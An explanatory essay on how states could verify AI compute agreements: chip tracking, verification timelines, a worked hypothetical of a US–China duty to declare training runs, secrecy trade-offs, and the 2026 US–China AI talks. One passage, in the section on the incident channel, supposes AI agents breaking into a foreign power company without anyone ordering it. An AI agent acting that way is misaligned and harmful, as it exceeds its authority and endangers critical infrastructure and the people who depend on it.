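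Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post that defends the plan, lists its main rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would enter basic information, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. There would also have to be a way to prove that these data centres ran the code they claimed. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government halt their work at any time.

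These rules depend on records to very different degrees. Anyone can copy a public database, so its entries would probably survive, but checking whether they are true requires logs that the data centre holds. Halting chips requires no old records, so a government with that power could still use it if it no longer trusted the other side's reports. This wouldn't help if someone had already trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere.

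*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, reports that the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the world had ten million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 20 days at 40% utilisation. Critics call the tracking Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten replies that it resembles the rules for controlled medicines, and that ordinary phones and computers can be exempt. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

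### How soon could states verify these agreements?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts agreements into five families. It estimates which ones states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

States can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal. They can also verify transfers of chips or of knowledge about AI risks, if the sending state accepts that the receiver might misuse them. They can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect this to become possible after five years. The researchers answer "maybe" on whether states could verify joint detection of emergencies in computing, and expect only limited verification of detailed rules for AI weapons.

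The agreements that work today are mostly those that need the fewest records of computing. For example, a state that sends 10,000 chips abroad has shipping papers, and the receiving state can count the chips. Limits on training are among the agreements that still need five years of work.

Other estimates are shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that most of its methods need years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates one to two years for the plan's verification technology. These estimates don't necessarily conflict with the longer ones, since building a working device takes less time than installing it in every large data centre and persuading a rival state to trust it. Fist and colleagues make verification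 technology one of their seven policy areas, and warn that without preparation now, their preferred way of slowing AI down will be impossible.

If the five-year estimate is right, an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on inspections and ordinary logs until about 2032.

### A US–China duty to declare training runs

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, examines a deliberately demanding hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and ban any run above that size that was undeclared or unmonitored. The agreement would not limit AI development, because each side only wants to avoid being surprised by the other.

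National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to make tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both states would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield some secrets. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

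Suppose the agreement takes effect in 2028 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and our developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 on all 100,000 of its chips.

| Date | Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2029 | The developer gives notice of the run | Signed notice with the site, chips and dates; dated receipt | Both governments and the secretariat |
| 1 March | Training starts | Chip inventory for that day, hash of the starting weights | Secretariat |
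| March to May | The secretariat monitors the run | Daily reports of chip use, power readings | Secretariat; the developer keeps the full logs |
| 10 April | Power use is higher than expected, and inspectors visit | Request, inspectors' report, list of everything they copied | Both governments |
| 28 May | Training ends | Final compute figure, hash of the training transcript | Secretariat; the developer keeps the transcript |
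| 2034 | China disputes the declaration | All of the above | |

In 2034, China claims that the developer used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and spent the difference on a secret second model. The receipt shows that the notice arrived a month before training began, so the developer met its duty to give notice on time. The inventory lists 100,000 chips, which over 88 days could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 4.5 × 10^26 at 60%. China's figure is too high unless the developer had other chips.

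The range still allows for an undeclared run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. To narrow it, the secretariat asks for the full utilisation logs, checks them against the hashes it received in 2029, and compares them with the daily reports and power readings. It then has a trusted cluster replay some segments of the training transcript. The replay shows whether the declared run needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP or the developer exaggerated its size to hide a second one. The inspectors' report from April 2029 can explain the high power use, for example if they traced it to a faulty cooling system.

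If the developer has deleted the transcript, the secretariat can't replay anything. It can still show that the notice was on time and that China's figure is too high for the declared chips, but it can't rule out a smaller secret run.

A check in 2034 also comes far too late to warn anyone. At 60% utilisation, our developer could finish an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days, and a company with a million chips could do it in two. The agreement's main benefit therefore depends on daily reports. Old records still let each state find out whether the other's past declarations were honest, which should affect how far it trusts the next one.

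### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

The War on the Rocks article opens with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Inspectors had to visit sites to tell some underground tests from earthquakes, but the visits also gave them a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. According to the article, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

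The article draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival's defences that the state could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a building full of commercial secrets.

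AI data centres fall between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work.

Even totals can reveal sensitive information. Our developer's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports only 60 million available, a rival learns that a sixth of the cluster was out of service. The article warns that a series of such reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring and publications. Better AI makes it easier to find violations in the data, but also easier to extract secrets. If the parties hide more to protect those secrets, domestic opponents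 of the agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand more access.

This is a serious problem for long retention, because a state has to consider both what a rival can infer from its reports today and what better systems might infer from them in 2046. The article therefore proposes that monitoring separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It treats the idea that this can work for frontier compute against a determined state as conjecture.

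Harack and colleagues, writing before the article, are more optimistic. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that treaties also cover, developers can train large models across many small data centres, and better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They still think that within a few years states could verify compliance with rules for data centres while protecting each other's secrets. One of their schemes would put simple verification devices in every data centre and use a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to test sensitive data and reveal only the result. They point out that cryptography already lets computers verify each other across the internet.

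*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar check inside the data centre, where a secure processor would compare a chip's memory with the declared work without revealing either to the inspectors. But it says existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

These replies deal well with the secrets in any single check, but less well with patterns that build up over years. The secretariat could reduce that danger by storing only hashes, receipts and yes-or-no results, while each state kept its own detailed logs and opened them only in a dispute. But a state could then refuse to open its logs, so the agreement would need a penalty for refusing.

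### Where the US–China talks stand

No agreement on frontier AI that would depend on kept records is close. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, they established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

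At the next round of talks, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel, an agenda that did not include verification. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported this agenda and added that the talks had produced few tangible results so far.

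Trump and President Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but later said that they must be involved before any "major military operation". If the two states ever disagree about what they promised, they may have no agreed text to consult. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

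The incident channel would probably need records sooner than a training limit would. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government would want to show that nobody had ordered the attack. Logs of the agents' instructions and actions might prove that, while a phone call could not. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

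In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Verification of AI limits doesn't seem to have been on the public agenda. The two militaries have also been slow to finish a more ordinary memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it.

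### Disclosures now, or better hardware first?

Fist and colleagues want AI companies to start sharing more information now, including how far they have automated their own research. They ask Congress to require disclosures only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the intended behaviour of models. Disclosures about the science of AI would stay voluntary. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, under which developers would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

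Such reports could help the US government, but a summary of risks wouldn't let China check the size of a training run. For their reporting to be useful in a later treaty, companies would also have to keep detailed compute records and deposit hashes of them.

Researchers who favour secure hardware don't recommend that governments wait for it, even though ordinary logs are easier to falsify and inspections expose more secrets. MIRI wants work on secure chips and trusted computing to begin before states need them, and thinks states could set up some verification with current methods if they agreed to a halt. Waiting would also leave a gap in the evidence. If reliable hardware arrives in 2032 and a treaty then limits cumulative compute, many of the models it covers will have started from weights trained between 2027 and 2031.

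Others doubt that the United States and China will accept any limit worth verifying. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. US officials also refuse to negotiate over export controls, which China regards as an attempt to hold it back. A more fundamental obstacle, according to the War on the Rocks article, is that a state expecting a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage has no reason to give its rival any warning, however good the verification is.

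Harack and colleagues reply that verification can change which deals are politically possible. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible. But both governments also had to want that treaty, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Records could not have kept either state in the treaty, and the same would be true of an AI agreement. A state could, however, use signed copies of its rival's declarations to justify leaving.
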